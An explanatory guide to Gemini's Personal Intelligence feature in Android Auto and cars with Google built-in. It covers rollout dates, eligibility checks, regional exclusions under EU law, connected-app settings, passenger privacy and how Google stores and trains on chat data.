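# Gemini's access to Gmail, Photos and Maps in cars

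## What Google released and the systems it runs on

On 20 October 2026 Google began bringing Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, the software that shows an Android phone's apps on a car's screen. The feature lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, answer drivers using their own email, calendar, photos and other Google data. Some phone users had had it since January. Google promised to bring it "in the coming months" to cars with Google built-in, which run Google's software on their own computers without a phone (Bonifacic, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, 2026).

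Some coverage, including *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026), described the feature as though Android Auto and cars with Google built-in both already had it. Only Android Auto had it on the day of the release. For cars with Google built-in, most of the October news describes something still to come.

Leong gives two examples of the intended use. A driver says "Take me to my doctor's appointment", and Gemini finds the address in a calendar invitation, works out the route and starts navigation. Another driver, on the way to the airport, asks in one sentence for the gate number and flight status, and gets both without pulling over to search confirmation emails. The release was worldwide apart from some regions, according to HelenTech's *Google、Android Auto の Gemini で「パーソナルインテリジェンス」の展開を開始。Gmail や写真などを活用* (2026), a Japanese account of Google's announcement.

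### Gemini, Personal Intelligence and connected apps

Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and the assistant built on them. Google launched the assistant as Bard in 2023 and later renamed it (Estrada, *Google Adds Gemini AI-Assistant to Android Auto*). On phones and in Android Auto, it is the successor to Google Assistant, an older voice assistant that worked best with set phrases. Kim (2025) wrote in Google's post *Gemini is here for Android Auto* that drivers could "just speak naturally" with Gemini. They could also correct themselves midway or ask follow-up questions.

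Personal Intelligence is an optional feature of Gemini. If the user agrees, Gemini can read from Gmail, Google Calendar and the other Workspace apps (Google's office programs), and from Google Photos, Maps, YouTube and Search. The services a user has opened to Gemini are called that user's connected apps.

No apps are connected until the user turns the feature on in Gemini's settings, HelenTech reports. People who had already turned it on in the Gemini app get it in the car with no further step. This is convenient, but they may have agreed without considering that the car could speak an answer from their inbox in front of a passenger. Users who leave the feature off lose only personalized answers. They can still ask for navigation, music, phone calls and answers to general questions.

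Drivers could confuse Personal Intelligence with Magic Cue, another Android Auto feature that draws on private messages. According to Gadget Hacks, Magic Cue picks up the context of a question, looks for the answer in the user's text messages, email or calendar, and offers a reply that the driver can send with a single tap. Personal Intelligence responds to the driver's own spoken requests rather than helping with replies to other people.

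### Two ways for Google's software to be in a car

Who has the feature now depends on which computer runs it. Android Auto runs on the phone. Google's May 2025 announcement, *Driving just got more productive — and fun — with Gemini and more*, describes it as a way for a phone "to display the most helpful apps on your car screen". The car provides the screen, the speakers and the steering-wheel button, but the apps, the Google account and the assistant are on the phone, so Gemini in Android Auto doesn't work without it.

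Google can therefore change the assistant without anyone having to modify the car. Google calls the move from Google Assistant to Gemini on Android Auto a "server-side update", meaning it makes the switch on its own computers. Once an account and a phone are eligible, Gemini replaces Google Assistant when the phone connects to the car.

In a car with Google built-in, the computer behind the central screen runs Google Maps, the Google Play app store and the assistant. In 2025 Google called this "phone optional". The driver signs in to a personal Google Account on the car's display, and the car needs its own internet connection, for which Google recommends a mobile data plan. Some apps still work when the driver is offline or signed out. The carmaker matters much more here than with Android Auto. Gemini reaches existing cars through a software update, and its availability may depend on the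 manufacturer, language, region and data plan. This is probably part of why Android Auto came first in October, though accounts of Google's announcement include no explanation for the order.

What the built-in system offers in return is a connection to the vehicle. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, the Google post that introduced Gemini to these cars, gives several examples:

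- Gemini draws on the manufacturer's owner's manual, so a driver can ask how to stop the trunk lid from hitting a low garage ceiling and get an answer for that model. The detail varies by brand and model.
- In an electric car it can report the present battery level and an estimate of the level on arrival.
- "It's foggy and freezing in here" is enough to turn up the heat and switch on the defroster.

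Google adds seat controls to the list, and Gadget Hacks mentions help with an unfamiliar warning light on the dashboard. Kim suggested five uses for Gemini on Android Auto: finding places to stop, handling messages, looking things up in email and calendar, choosing music, and open conversation. None of them involved the car's controls or warning lights. In the autumn of 2026, Google was advertising Gemini's access to the driver's personal information on Android Auto, and its access to information about the car on the other system.

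Some cars with Google built-in also support Android Auto. Their drivers may already be able to use Personal Intelligence by connecting an eligible Android phone and talking to the phone's Gemini instead of the car's.

### How the release came about

In its October release, Google combined its previously separate efforts to put Gemini into cars and to give it access to personal data.

| Date | Step |
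|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Google announces that Gemini will come to both car systems |
| 20 November 2025 | Gemini starts on Android Auto, in 45 languages |
| January 2026 | Personal Intelligence opens to paying users in the United States |
| March 2026 | Free users in the United States get it too |
| 30 April 2026 | Gemini starts in cars with Google built-in, in English in the United States |
| 4 September 2026 | Google starts to remove Google Assistant from phones and Android Auto |
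| 20 October 2026 | Personal Intelligence starts on Android Auto |

The first date comes from Android Authority's *Google shows off Gemini for Android Auto and cars with Google Built-in* (2025). Most of these dates mark the start of a gradual release, so a driver with a compatible phone could still wait a long time for access. For example, Kim wrote in a post on 20 November that Gemini was starting to roll out on Android Auto that day and would continue to do so "over the coming months".

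Google's forecasts for cars have tended to run late. In May 2025 the company expected Gemini on Android Auto "in the coming months", and it took about six. It expected Gemini in cars with Google built-in, including the Lincoln Nautilus, Renault R5 and Honda Passport, "later this year", but the rollout that Agnihotri announced began on 30 April 2026, at first only in English and in one country. In October 2026 Google promised Personal Intelligence for cars with Google built-in, again "in the coming months", which had previously meant about half a year. By early December, six weeks later, Google appears not to have announced that the feature had started in these cars. Its help pages describe Gemini as available in them, but this refers to the assistant without Personal Intelligence.

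Until September, Android Auto drivers who did not want Gemini could put off the upgrade and keep Google Assistant. That option is now disappearing. The change affects only which assistant answers. Personal Intelligence remains a separate choice, so moving a driver to Gemini does not give it access to their photos or search history.

### What was new in October

When Google first showed Gemini for cars in May 2025, one of its examples was finding the location of a child's soccer game in a crowded Gmail inbox. By November 2025, Gemini could already search a driver's email in Android Auto. Kim suggested the request "I think the address is in my email. Can you check and navigate there?" for a driver with a hotel booked that night, and said that Gemini could also summarize unread emails. It could check the calendar, take notes and add to a to-do list, using Google Calendar, Keep and Tasks or Samsung's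 calendar, notes and reminder apps.

When Google launched Personal Intelligence on phones in January 2026, its post described the older connections between Gemini and Google's apps as "basic information retrieval" and distinguished Personal Intelligence from them. According to HelenTech's summary of the October announcement, Gemini can retrieve a specific item, such as an email, a photo or a saved place, and can reason across several sources at once. Android Auto drivers already had much of the first ability, so the second accounts for most of what is new.

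Google's examples from October, as HelenTech lists them, go further beyond the previous year's capabilities in some cases than in others. The request for directions to a medical appointment is close to the 2025 hotel request. In both, Gemini finds one address in one place and passes it to Maps. The main difference is that the driver in Google's 2025 example told the assistant to look in the email, whereas the driver in the 2026 example only names the appointment, and Gemini has to work out that it should check the calendar.

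To answer the question about the flight, Gemini has to combine the driver's own data with current information in one answer. A confirmation email from last week may include the booking and the gate, but it won't show whether the plane is late today.

In a third example, the driver asks for directions to the car wash in a photo from the previous week, and gets its name and the route without stopping to look for the picture. Google did not advertise access to photos for the 2025 version. A fourth example draws on the previous day's conversation with Gemini, in which the driver talked about a coffee shop.

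The example that differs most from the old feature is a request for an indoor restaurant along the route with the driver's usual kind of atmosphere. If the driver is vegetarian, Gemini favors suitable restaurants even though the request didn't mention diet. Gemini has to infer this preference from past data rather than look up a single fact. A mistake would be harder to notice than a wrong address, because the driver hears the list of restaurants but not the assumption behind it.

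The older announcements also mention Maps and YouTube, but for public information and ordinary playback. In November 2025 Gemini could already use Google Maps for reviews, opening hours and places along a route, and play songs from YouTube Music. Personal Intelligence adds the user's own record in those services, such as the places they have saved in Maps.

These examples all come from Google and show Gemini succeeding. Google published no figures for how often Gemini gets such requests right in a car.

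Cars with Google built-in are further behind. In April 2026, Agnihotri still listed access to Gmail and Calendar among the features Gemini would offer there "in the near future", along with Google Home, which controls household devices. Drivers of these cars did not yet have even the simple lookups that had come to Android Auto five months earlier. The promised release could bring them both the hotel address lookup and the vegetarian restaurant suggestion at about the same time.

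### How many cars

Google says more than 250 million cars are compatible with Android Auto. It gave that figure in May 2025, in November 2025 and in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, an update from May 2026. Since the figure did not change in a year, it is better treated as a round minimum than as a current count. Many drivers of these cars may use an iPhone or never connect a phone.

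For cars with Google built-in, the company counts models instead. There were more than 50 in May 2025 and more than 100, from 16 brands, a year later. These figures don't measure how many of the cars are on the road.

General Motors planned to bring Gemini to about 4 million Cadillac, Chevrolet, Buick and GMC vehicles in the United States, of model year 2022 and newer, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. The company called it one of the largest deployments of Gemini in the industry. GM announced the plan a couple of days before Google's own announcement on 30 April, according to Techopedia's *Google's Gemini Car Rollout Brings AI to the Dashboard*. The figure counts vehicles eligible for the Gemini assistant, and it predates the promise of Personal Intelligence for such cars by almost six months. GM also plans its own assistant, trained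 on the company's vehicle data.

None of these figures measures how many people use Personal Intelligence while driving. On Android Auto, it is limited to drivers who connect an Android phone with Gemini, have a qualifying account and have turned the feature on, so the number of users must be far smaller than 250 million.

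## Checking that a car, phone and account qualify

Drivers can make most of these checks at home. When a check fails, an icon on the car's screen, a menu entry or an invitation in the Gemini app is usually missing. Different causes can produce the same result, so ruling them out in order saves time.

### The car's system and the phone's assistant

A driver who isn't sure which system the car is using can check by disconnecting the phone. If Google Maps and the voice assistant disappear from the car's screen, they were running on the phone through Android Auto. If they stay, the car has Google built-in.

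With Android Auto, the next check is whether the phone uses Gemini or still uses Google Assistant. Google says that a "spark" icon appears when the driver activates Gemini, replacing the multi-colored dot or microphone used for Google Assistant. The button that starts Gemini may still look like a microphone, so the icon to check is the one on the screen after activation. *Chat with Gemini in your car*, a Google help page from September 2026, tells drivers to tap "Microphone" to begin.

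If the old icon appears, the driver should first switch to Gemini on the phone. According to Kim, the car switches later and shows a small notice on its display when Gemini is ready. A driver who has used Gemini on the phone for months and still sees the old icon in the car may just be waiting for the gradual release.

In a car with Google built-in, Gemini should appear in the list of assistants in the car's settings, under Google and then Assistant. If it doesn't, Google advises updating the vehicle's software. Buick tells its owners that the car needs the latest version of Google Maps, which updates itself in the background, and that the driver must be signed in to a Google Account. The driver then checks Google Play for updates to Google Assistant and waits for a prompt to switch to Gemini. If no prompt comes, Buick suggests restarting the system, often by holding the End Call button on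 the steering wheel while the car is in park. If that fails, Gemini may not be available in that car yet.

### Why a built-in car still needs the phone

Most functions of a car with Google built-in work without a phone, but personal answers require the driver's phone to be connected. For now, drivers can get these answers only from the phone's assistant through Android Auto, in models that support it, because the built-in Gemini doesn't have Personal Intelligence yet. Google has promised a version for the built-in system, which will also need a connected phone.

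Drivers could easily miss this, because signing in to a Google Account on the car's display seems to be all the identification the car should need. Google warns more generally in its existing instructions that some features of the built-in assistant may require the driver to pair a phone by Bluetooth and turn on notifications, but it doesn't list them. Reading out incoming text messages is probably one of them, since the messages arrive on the phone.

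### The account and its owner

Personal Intelligence works only with personal Google Accounts. The account rules that applied when it came to Android Auto were already in place for phones by July 2026. Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, excludes Workspace business, enterprise and education accounts, which employers, schools and universities manage. A Google help page also excludes supervised accounts, which parents manage for their children.

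A work account is the hardest problem for a driver to recognize, because Gemini may otherwise work normally. Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* explains that an adult can use the assistant with a work account if the employer has a qualifying edition of Workspace. That driver sees the spark icon and gets answers to general questions, but not personalized ones. The problem appears sooner in a car with Google built-in, because Google says the setup steps on the car's display don't work with an account from an employer, school or other organization.

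Many people have a personal and a work account on the same phone, and they can check in the Gemini app which one it is using. Switching to the personal account makes the driver eligible, but it also changes which data Gemini can read. For example, Gemini still won't see a meeting that exists only in the work calendar.

The account holder must also be 18 or over. (The product page has "over the age of 18" in one place, but the help page makes clear that 18-year-olds qualify.) Where people can drive at 16 or 17, some licensed drivers will therefore have Gemini's navigation and music but not Personal Intelligence. The age limit applies only to the account holder. Google warns parents that anyone in the vehicle, including children, can use Gemini in Android Auto, so a child can ask an adult's assistant questions.

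The best single way to check an account is to open the Gemini app on the phone. If the account is eligible, the app shows a card inviting the user to opt in, with a "Get started" button. A missing card does not necessarily mean the account is ineligible, because Google has released the feature gradually and may not have reached that user. The card can also be missing because an activity setting that the feature depends on is off. Google suggests that people who meet the conditions but see no card try connecting Workspace and Google Photos manually in the app's settings.

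Some older instructions are now wrong because Google has dropped three requirements that the same help page still listed in March 2026: a paid Google AI plan, a location in the United States and Gemini set to English. At that time, the page also listed Personal Intelligence as unavailable in Live chats, Gemini's open-ended conversation mode. Google may have changed that too, but asking an ordinary question is a safer way to test the feature in the car than starting with "Let's talk Live".

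A correct answer about a hotel booking doesn't prove that Personal Intelligence is on, because the older email lookup could also produce it. Where the Photos connection is available, a request that depends on the user's photos is a better test.

### Country and language

Google offers Personal Intelligence worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. The European Economic Area is the 27 European Union countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

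Most of the places on this list were excluded before the car release. When Google extended the feature to paying subscribers around the world earlier in 2026, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom "for now", according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. Nigeria was not among those exclusions, but it was on Google's list by July. As of early December, Google appears not to have removed any country from the list.

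The opt-in card doesn't appear in excluded countries, though Gemini may otherwise work as usual in the car. Google lists places but doesn't explain whether eligibility depends on the account's home country or the driver's current location, so the feature may not work for an American renting a car in Italy or an Italian driving in Florida.

The connection between Google Photos and Gemini isn't available in Texas or Illinois because of state privacy laws, according to Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation*. Drivers there can't get answers based on their photos, even if their car, phone and account otherwise qualify. The restriction is probably due to face recognition. Before Gemini can personalize answers from a user's photos, the user has to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the people in them, and mark which face is their own. Both states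 have laws on collecting biometric data such as face measurements.

Language is the last thing to check because it now excludes few people on Android Auto. Thurrott reported that the worldwide release covered all the languages Gemini supports. The driver's language and region must be on both of Google's lists, one for Gemini and one for Android Auto. In cars with Google built-in, Gemini started in US English only, and Google promised more languages and countries without giving dates.

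### How far the Digital Markets Act explains the exclusion

Google's October post gave no reason for leaving these countries out, but two outside reports offered their own explanations. Hall (2026), in *Android Auto just got more intelligent*, blamed "regulatory hurdles" without naming a law. The technology site How-To Geek linked the exclusion to the EU's Digital Markets Act and similar laws.

The Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated. The duties apply mainly to their "core platform services". Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had Search, Maps, YouTube and the Android operating system among its designated services since 2023. The Commission considered Gmail but decided not to designate it.

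Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not do any of the following without the user's consent:

- process, for online advertising, personal data from people's use of other companies' services that run on the gatekeeper's platform
- combine personal data from a core platform service with personal data from its other services or from third parties
- use personal data from a core platform service in another service that it provides separately, or the other way round
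- sign users in to its other services in order to combine their data

The second and third prohibitions describe much of what Personal Intelligence does. If Gemini picks a restaurant using a driver's saved places in Maps and a booking in Gmail, it combines data from a core platform service with data from another service. The rule applies even though Gmail is exempt from designation, because it covers combinations with any other Google service. Even a request for directions to a doctor's appointment sends an address from Calendar to Maps, which the third prohibition could cover.

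The four prohibitions do not apply if the user consents. The gatekeeper must present a specific choice, and the consent must meet the standard of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Users must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and by a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once in a year.

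The Act sets a legal standard that Google's opt-in for Personal Intelligence would have to meet, rather than simply banning the feature, and the opt-in is already close to what Article 5(2) demands. A regulator might still object to at least two parts of the process. The "Connect all" button opens every available app in a single tap, which may not count as a specific choice. Opting out fully is also more work than opting in, because Google explains that Gemini may keep using a disconnected app's information unless the user also deletes the chats that contain it. Fines under the Act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is reason enough for Google to settle these questions before a release.

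The Act explains the geographic pattern less well, because Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria are outside the EU and the Act does not protect drivers there. The United Kingdom has its own law for dominant technology companies, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, but it works through requirements that the regulator writes for each company and contains no general rule like Article 5(2). Switzerland and Nigeria appear to have no close counterpart.

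Privacy law matches the list better. The GDPR applies across the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU, and Switzerland and Nigeria brought new data protection laws into force in 2023. These laws are stricter about sensitive information, such as health and biometric data, and an inbox or photo library often contains both. But privacy law doesn't fully account for the list either, because Brazil's law also resembles the GDPR and Brazil is not on the list.

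In Texas and Illinois, Google withheld only the Photos connection. It could have done the same in Europe if face recognition were the only obstacle. Instead it withheld the whole feature, which suggests a broader concern. In the EU, which accounts for 27 of the 33 countries, the Digital Markets Act's rules on combining data are probably part of the reason. For the other six, Google may be responding to privacy law, or treating Europe as one market for convenience. Nigeria's late addition remains unexplained.

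### Four drivers

An adult in Ohio qualifies without a paid plan if they connect an Android phone to the car, see the spark icon and use a personal account. If the opt-in card is in the Gemini app, they only have to decide what to connect. The same driver in Texas or Illinois couldn't get answers from photos.

If a sales representative in the United States has only a work account on the phone, Gemini may start navigation and answer general questions, but it won't offer Personal Intelligence, and no setting in the car will change that. Adding a personal account solves the eligibility problem but helps little if the client addresses are all in the work inbox. Forwarding them to a private inbox could break the employer's rules.

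A driver in Germany with a recent phone, a personal account and a paid Google AI plan meets every requirement except the country. Switching Gemini to English doesn't help, and neither does the subscription, because Google also left Europe out of the release to paying subscribers. Where Gemini is available in the car, the driver can still use it for directions, calls, messages and music, but has to name the destination instead of asking Gemini to work it out from personal data.

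The last driver owns a car with Google built-in and has left the phone at home. The car can still navigate to an address the driver gives it, change the temperature and, in some models, answer questions from the owner's manual. Some of these functions need the car to have its own internet connection. The car can't find the dentist's address in the driver's email. In December 2026 the built-in system couldn't do this even with the phone in the car. Once Google releases the feature for built-in systems, the driver will need to have the phone in the car to use it.

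## Deciding which apps to connect

Drivers choose their connected apps on the phone, and the choice carries over to Android Auto. They may have made it months before it affected the car, so a driver who isn't sure what they agreed to may want to check the settings before the next trip with passengers.

### Where the switches are

In the Gemini app, the driver taps the profile picture or initial at the top, then Personal Intelligence, then Connected Apps. Google lists four switches there: Google Workspace, Google Photos, Search services and YouTube. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* also lists a fifth, for contacts, which is available only to people in the United States who use English and pay for the AI Ultra plan.

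People who have never opted in start from the invitation card. After tapping "Get started", they can choose "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect". "Choose apps" takes a little longer but is usually the better option, because some of the switches are far more useful to a driver than others.

Most of the switches also depend on a setting elsewhere in the Google Account:

- Workspace needs "Smart features in other Google products".
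- Search services need Web & App Activity, Google's record of what a person does in Search, Maps and similar services.
- YouTube needs YouTube History.
- Photos needs "Estimate missing locations" as well as Face Groups.

All of the apps need Keep Activity, the setting that saves a person's chats with Gemini. Anyone who turned it off for privacy has to turn it back on to get personal answers.

According to Google's launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), people who had already connected apps to Gemini keep those connections for basic lookups. Once they begin turning on Personal Intelligence, Google turns the old connections off and asks them to choose again. A driver who starts the setup and then taps "Don't connect" may therefore lose the simple email search that worked in the car before.

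The driver can stop Gemini from using an app by turning off that app's switch on the same screen. The driver can also turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat, using the switch under Tools in the text box, but it is on again in the next new chat. If the driver turns it off partway through, Gemini can still use what came earlier in that chat. Gemini doesn't personalize temporary chats or save them to the user's activity. Google's instructions for the single-chat switch and temporary chats are for the app's screen, so these options suit a conversation at home better than one at the wheel, and the list of connected apps is the more dependable control for the car.

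To make Gemini forget a fact, the driver has to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app that contains it, or Gemini could find it again. The chats are on the Gemini website under "Settings & help" and then "Activity", and in My Activity, Google's general page for account history.

If a person deletes or changes something in a connected app, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the change. For example, after a clinic moves an appointment to another building, Gemini could still direct the driver to the old address.

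Google plans a separate switch for cars with Google built-in. When the feature reaches those cars, drivers should check both the car's setting and the phone's.

### Agreeing before the car was involved

Personal Intelligence became available to its first users nine months before it came to Android Auto. At launch, Woodward listed the web, Android and iOS as the places it would work. Someone who tapped "Connect all" that month was agreeing to get answers on a screen they could usually keep private.

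In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, Brady Snyder described seeing a pop-up several times, on different devices, in the first weeks after the launch. It invited him to "supercharge" Gemini and offered two buttons, "Get Started" and "Not now". A person who chooses "Not now" can expect to see the pop-up again, but accepting once keeps the feature on until they change it in the settings.

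Google's Woodward wrote that connecting apps is off by default and that people decide "exactly which apps to connect". This is compatible with Snyder's account, because repeated invitations to connect apps make it more likely that some people accept just to clear the screen and later forget doing so. It is unknown how many drivers have done this. Checking the list of connected apps takes less than a minute, so it is worth doing even if the problem is rare.

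Snyder's experience shows how easily a user can misjudge the settings. He writes about phones for a living and had decided to keep Personal Intelligence off, but then found that part of it, "Past Gemini chats", was on. This feature lets Gemini use earlier conversations to shape new answers, and it has its own switch on the Personal Intelligence page. Snyder reported in January 2026 that it was on by default even for people who had pressed "Not now". Google had offered the same function since the previous summer under the name Personal Context.

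By August, Google was calling the function Memory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalize later ones. Disconnecting Gmail or Photos doesn't change this, because a driver who discussed a debt or a diagnosis with Gemini at home gave it that information directly. To keep a past chat out of later answers, the driver can delete it or turn Memory off.

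Memory is also useful on the road. It is what a driver needs to ask for directions to the coffee shop from yesterday's conversation.

### What each switch opens

Each switch covers more than the app a driver is likely to have in mind.

| Switch | What a driver can gain | What else it opens to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Addresses of appointments and hotels, flight bookings | All of Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet |
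| Search services | Places saved in Maps, suggestions that fit past habits | Saved activity in Search, Shopping, News, Flights and Hotels |
| Google Photos | The name of a place in a picture, a license plate number | Faces, relationships, and where and when the user took pictures |
| YouTube | Suggestions that fit the user's interests | YouTube History |
| Past Gemini chats | Continuing an earlier conversation | Anything the user has told Gemini and not deleted |

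Workspace is the most useful connection for a driver, and Leong's two examples, the doctor's appointment and the airport gate, both depend on it. Workspace also gives Gemini the broadest access, because a single switch covers Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A driver can't let Gemini see the address of a meeting without also giving it access to years of email and any tax return or contract in Drive.

The Search services switch has a similar problem. Maps is the part that matters in a car, but the switch also covers what the person has typed into Search, including AI Mode, its conversational version. People often ask a search engine things they wouldn't put in an email. A driver who leaves the switch off loses answers based on saved places and past habits, but Google says Gemini can still use public information from Maps, such as addresses.

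Connecting Photos can be useful for car owners. Woodward described standing in line at a tire shop and needing the license plate number of the family's minivan. Gemini found it in a photo and found the van's exact version in Gmail. It had also suggested all-weather tires because the family's photos showed road trips to Oklahoma.

In the same example, the Photos connection let Gemini infer where the family drove and why, though no one had written that down. According to Google, photo data can show a person's interests, their relationships to the people in the pictures and where they have been, partly because Gemini can link the person's face to locations and times. That is a lot of access to give for someone who wants a license plate number twice a year. Snyder uses the search tool inside Google Photos instead.

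Connecting YouTube adds the least in a car. None of the examples Google gave for Android Auto in October clearly depends on a person's viewing history, and playing music doesn't require it. Most drivers can leave YouTube disconnected without noticing a difference.

### Answers that passengers can hear

Everyone in a car can hear a private answer read aloud, whereas on a phone it usually appears on a screen that one person is holding. A route on the car's central display may also show the destination.

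Google has a safeguard for some of this. Woodward wrote that Gemini aims to avoid making assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks. That could prevent an unprompted remark about a medical condition, but it helps less when the driver asks for directions to "my appointment" and the answer includes the name of a fertility clinic. Many things a passenger shouldn't hear about, such as a job interview, a surprise party or a jeweler's receipt, also don't belong to any sensitive category.

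A driver with passengers can avoid most of this by naming the destination. Gemini doesn't need to search the calendar if the driver says "Navigate to 40 Park Street." Starting the route before the passengers get in also works.

Passengers can ask questions too, and Gemini may answer a voice it doesn't recognize. The simplest test is to park and have a friend ask for something harmless from the calendar. If Gemini answers, anyone in the car can probably get information from whatever apps the driver has connected.

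Gemini can also start by accident, such as when it picks up a sound that resembles "Hey Google". Google notes that a recording may begin a few seconds before activation, so it may include part of a conversation between passengers. Google also asks users to get permission before they record other people in a Live chat. Few drivers are likely to ask every passenger, but the request is a reason to avoid long Live conversations in a full car.

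In a shared car with Android Auto, the assistant uses the account on the connected phone, so a driver who borrows the car and connects a different phone doesn't get access to the owner's inbox. Problems are more likely when two people travel together, because the car may connect to the passenger's phone and look up the driver's "next appointment" in the passenger's calendar. Couples who share a car can avoid this by checking whose phone is connected before either of them asks a personal question. Someone who borrows both the car and the owner's unlocked phone can access all the personal data available through that phone.

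Cars with Google built-in need more care because drivers sign in on the car's own display, and the account could still be there when someone else drives or after a sale. Personal Intelligence will need the owner's phone in these cars, so a borrower without that phone should not get personal answers. This is an inference, and Google may add other protections. It is sensible to sign out before selling the car or returning a rental, whether or not the feature has arrived.

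### From a spoken request to a stored chat

When a driver says "Take me to my doctor's appointment", Google handles at least four kinds of data under different rules: the recording, the driver's location, the calendar entry and the answer.

Google transcribes speech and, if Keep Activity is on, saves both the recording and the transcript. It uses the transcript to improve its services, as it does with typed messages, but uses the recording for this only if the user turns on a separate setting.

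Google always collects at least a Gemini user's general area, based on the internet connection or on the home and work addresses in the account. The phone can add a precise location if the user permits it. Gemini may also get the precise location from Android Auto, even when the driver has turned it off for the Google app. Android Auto has its own location setting, so a driver who wants to withhold their precise location has to change both.

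Before storing the location with the chat, Google widens it to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users. This doesn't change the text of the chat, so a clinic's name and street remain if the chat mentions them.

Gemini takes what it needs from the calendar and passes the destination to Maps. The trip is then recorded in both the Gemini chat and Maps. Maps keeps its record under its own rules, and deleting the Gemini chat doesn't delete it. A person who wants no trace of the trip has to clear the Maps history too.

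The finished chat goes into Gemini Apps Activity. How long it stays there depends on the settings and on whether anyone at Google or its contractors has read it:

| Chat | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with Keep Activity on | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chat, or any chat with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| Chat that a human reviewer has seen | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |

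Reviewers see only a portion of chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google separates the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. A user can't delete a reviewed copy because Google no longer connects it with the account. Even with Keep Activity off, Google may have people look at chats to deal with safety problems and abuse.

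When drivers switch from Google Assistant to Gemini, Google may copy up to 90 days of their saved requests to call or message people into their Gemini activity. Drivers can delete these entries like any others.

Google doesn't use Gemini chats to choose advertisements, and it has promised to tell users clearly if that changes.

### What Google trains on

Woodward wrote in January that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google trains its models on limited information such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data. In the minivan example, Google would train on the request for the license plate number and the answer, with personal details filtered, but not on the photo of the plate. Woodward explained that Google wants its models to learn how to find a plate number when someone asks, not the number itself.

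The present rule does limit exposure, because Google's training material comes from what Gemini handles in conversation rather than from whole inboxes, which would include thousands of messages the owner never asked about. A driver who connects Gmail and asks one question a month exposes much less email to training than someone who asks ten a day, even if their inboxes are the same size.

But Google's help text explains that, besides "prompts and responses", Google also trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from emails, files and photos while preparing an answer. If an email is short or especially relevant to the request, the summary may be the email itself. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* quoted the sentences about summaries and excerpts, and added that "no inbox is really an island". Snyder had understood that Google would use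 only prompts for training.

The exception for short emails matters a good deal in a car, because drivers mostly want an address, a time or a booking number, and the email that contains it is often only a few lines long. For example, a typical appointment reminder has little more than the patient's name, the clinic and the date, so Gemini could pass along the whole email when the driver asks about the appointment.

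Privacy then depends on how well Google filters the data. Google says it takes steps to "reduce" personal information before training, or applies techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random variation so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. It makes an exception when it needs to address abuse or harm. Software should recognize names, phone numbers and license plates fairly easily because they follow patterns, but facts that identify someone only in combination are harder to detect. For example, "the dialysis center near the school where my wife teaches" contains no name or number, yet in a small town it may identify one family. Emails also contain information about other people, who never agreed to its use.

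The chance that a model will later repeat one driver's appointment to a stranger is probably very small. It seems more likely that a reviewer will read an excerpt that still has an identifying detail in it. Google gives no error rate for the filtering in either the launch post or the help text, so nobody outside the company can estimate how often that happens. Google advises people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they wouldn't want it to use for training, which, taken literally, would rule out most people's Gmail.

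Woodward asked users to give a "thumbs down" when Gemini makes a mistake with personal information. But once a user submits feedback, reviewers may look at some of the Gmail messages or pictures involved, which they otherwise see only in cases of abuse or harm. If Keep Activity is off, the feedback can also include the previous 24 hours of chats. When Gemini gets something private wrong, correcting it in the conversation is safer than submitting feedback.

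Drivers could easily assume that Google's stricter promises about some of its other products also apply in the car. Google states in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that Gemini in Gmail does not retain a user's data, and that Google doesn't train its main models on personal emails. That statement describes the Gemini tools inside Gmail, such as the one that summarizes a long message, but the assistant in Android Auto is part of the Gemini app, which saves chats. Google makes a comparable promise about training for Google Photos, but its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* warns that other services may have different policies.

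A driver can't get personal answers while keeping chats out of training altogether, because Personal Intelligence requires Keep Activity, which also permits the training. Temporary chats avoid the training but aren't personalized. A driver who wants personal answers can still shorten the storage period, ask fewer sensitive questions or connect fewer apps. Anyone who finds these measures insufficient can leave the apps disconnected.

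### What the carmaker can receive

Google's privacy notice for Gemini covers both Android Auto and cars with Google built-in, but it doesn't specify what data a carmaker receives. It details what Google collects and how Google's services share data with one another. For other companies, it gives only the general rule that Gemini shares what is necessary to complete a task and that those companies follow their own policies.

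The design of the two systems gives some indication of what the manufacturer can see. With Android Auto, the assistant runs on the phone, so the car has no obvious need for the driver's emails. The car does display the route and play the answer, and whether the manufacturer records any of that depends on the car's own software. In a car with Google built-in, Gemini can operate some of the vehicle's controls, so Google's software and the vehicle must exchange some data. That exchange could be limited to commands, such as a new temperature, and doesn't necessarily let the manufacturer read the conversation that led to them.

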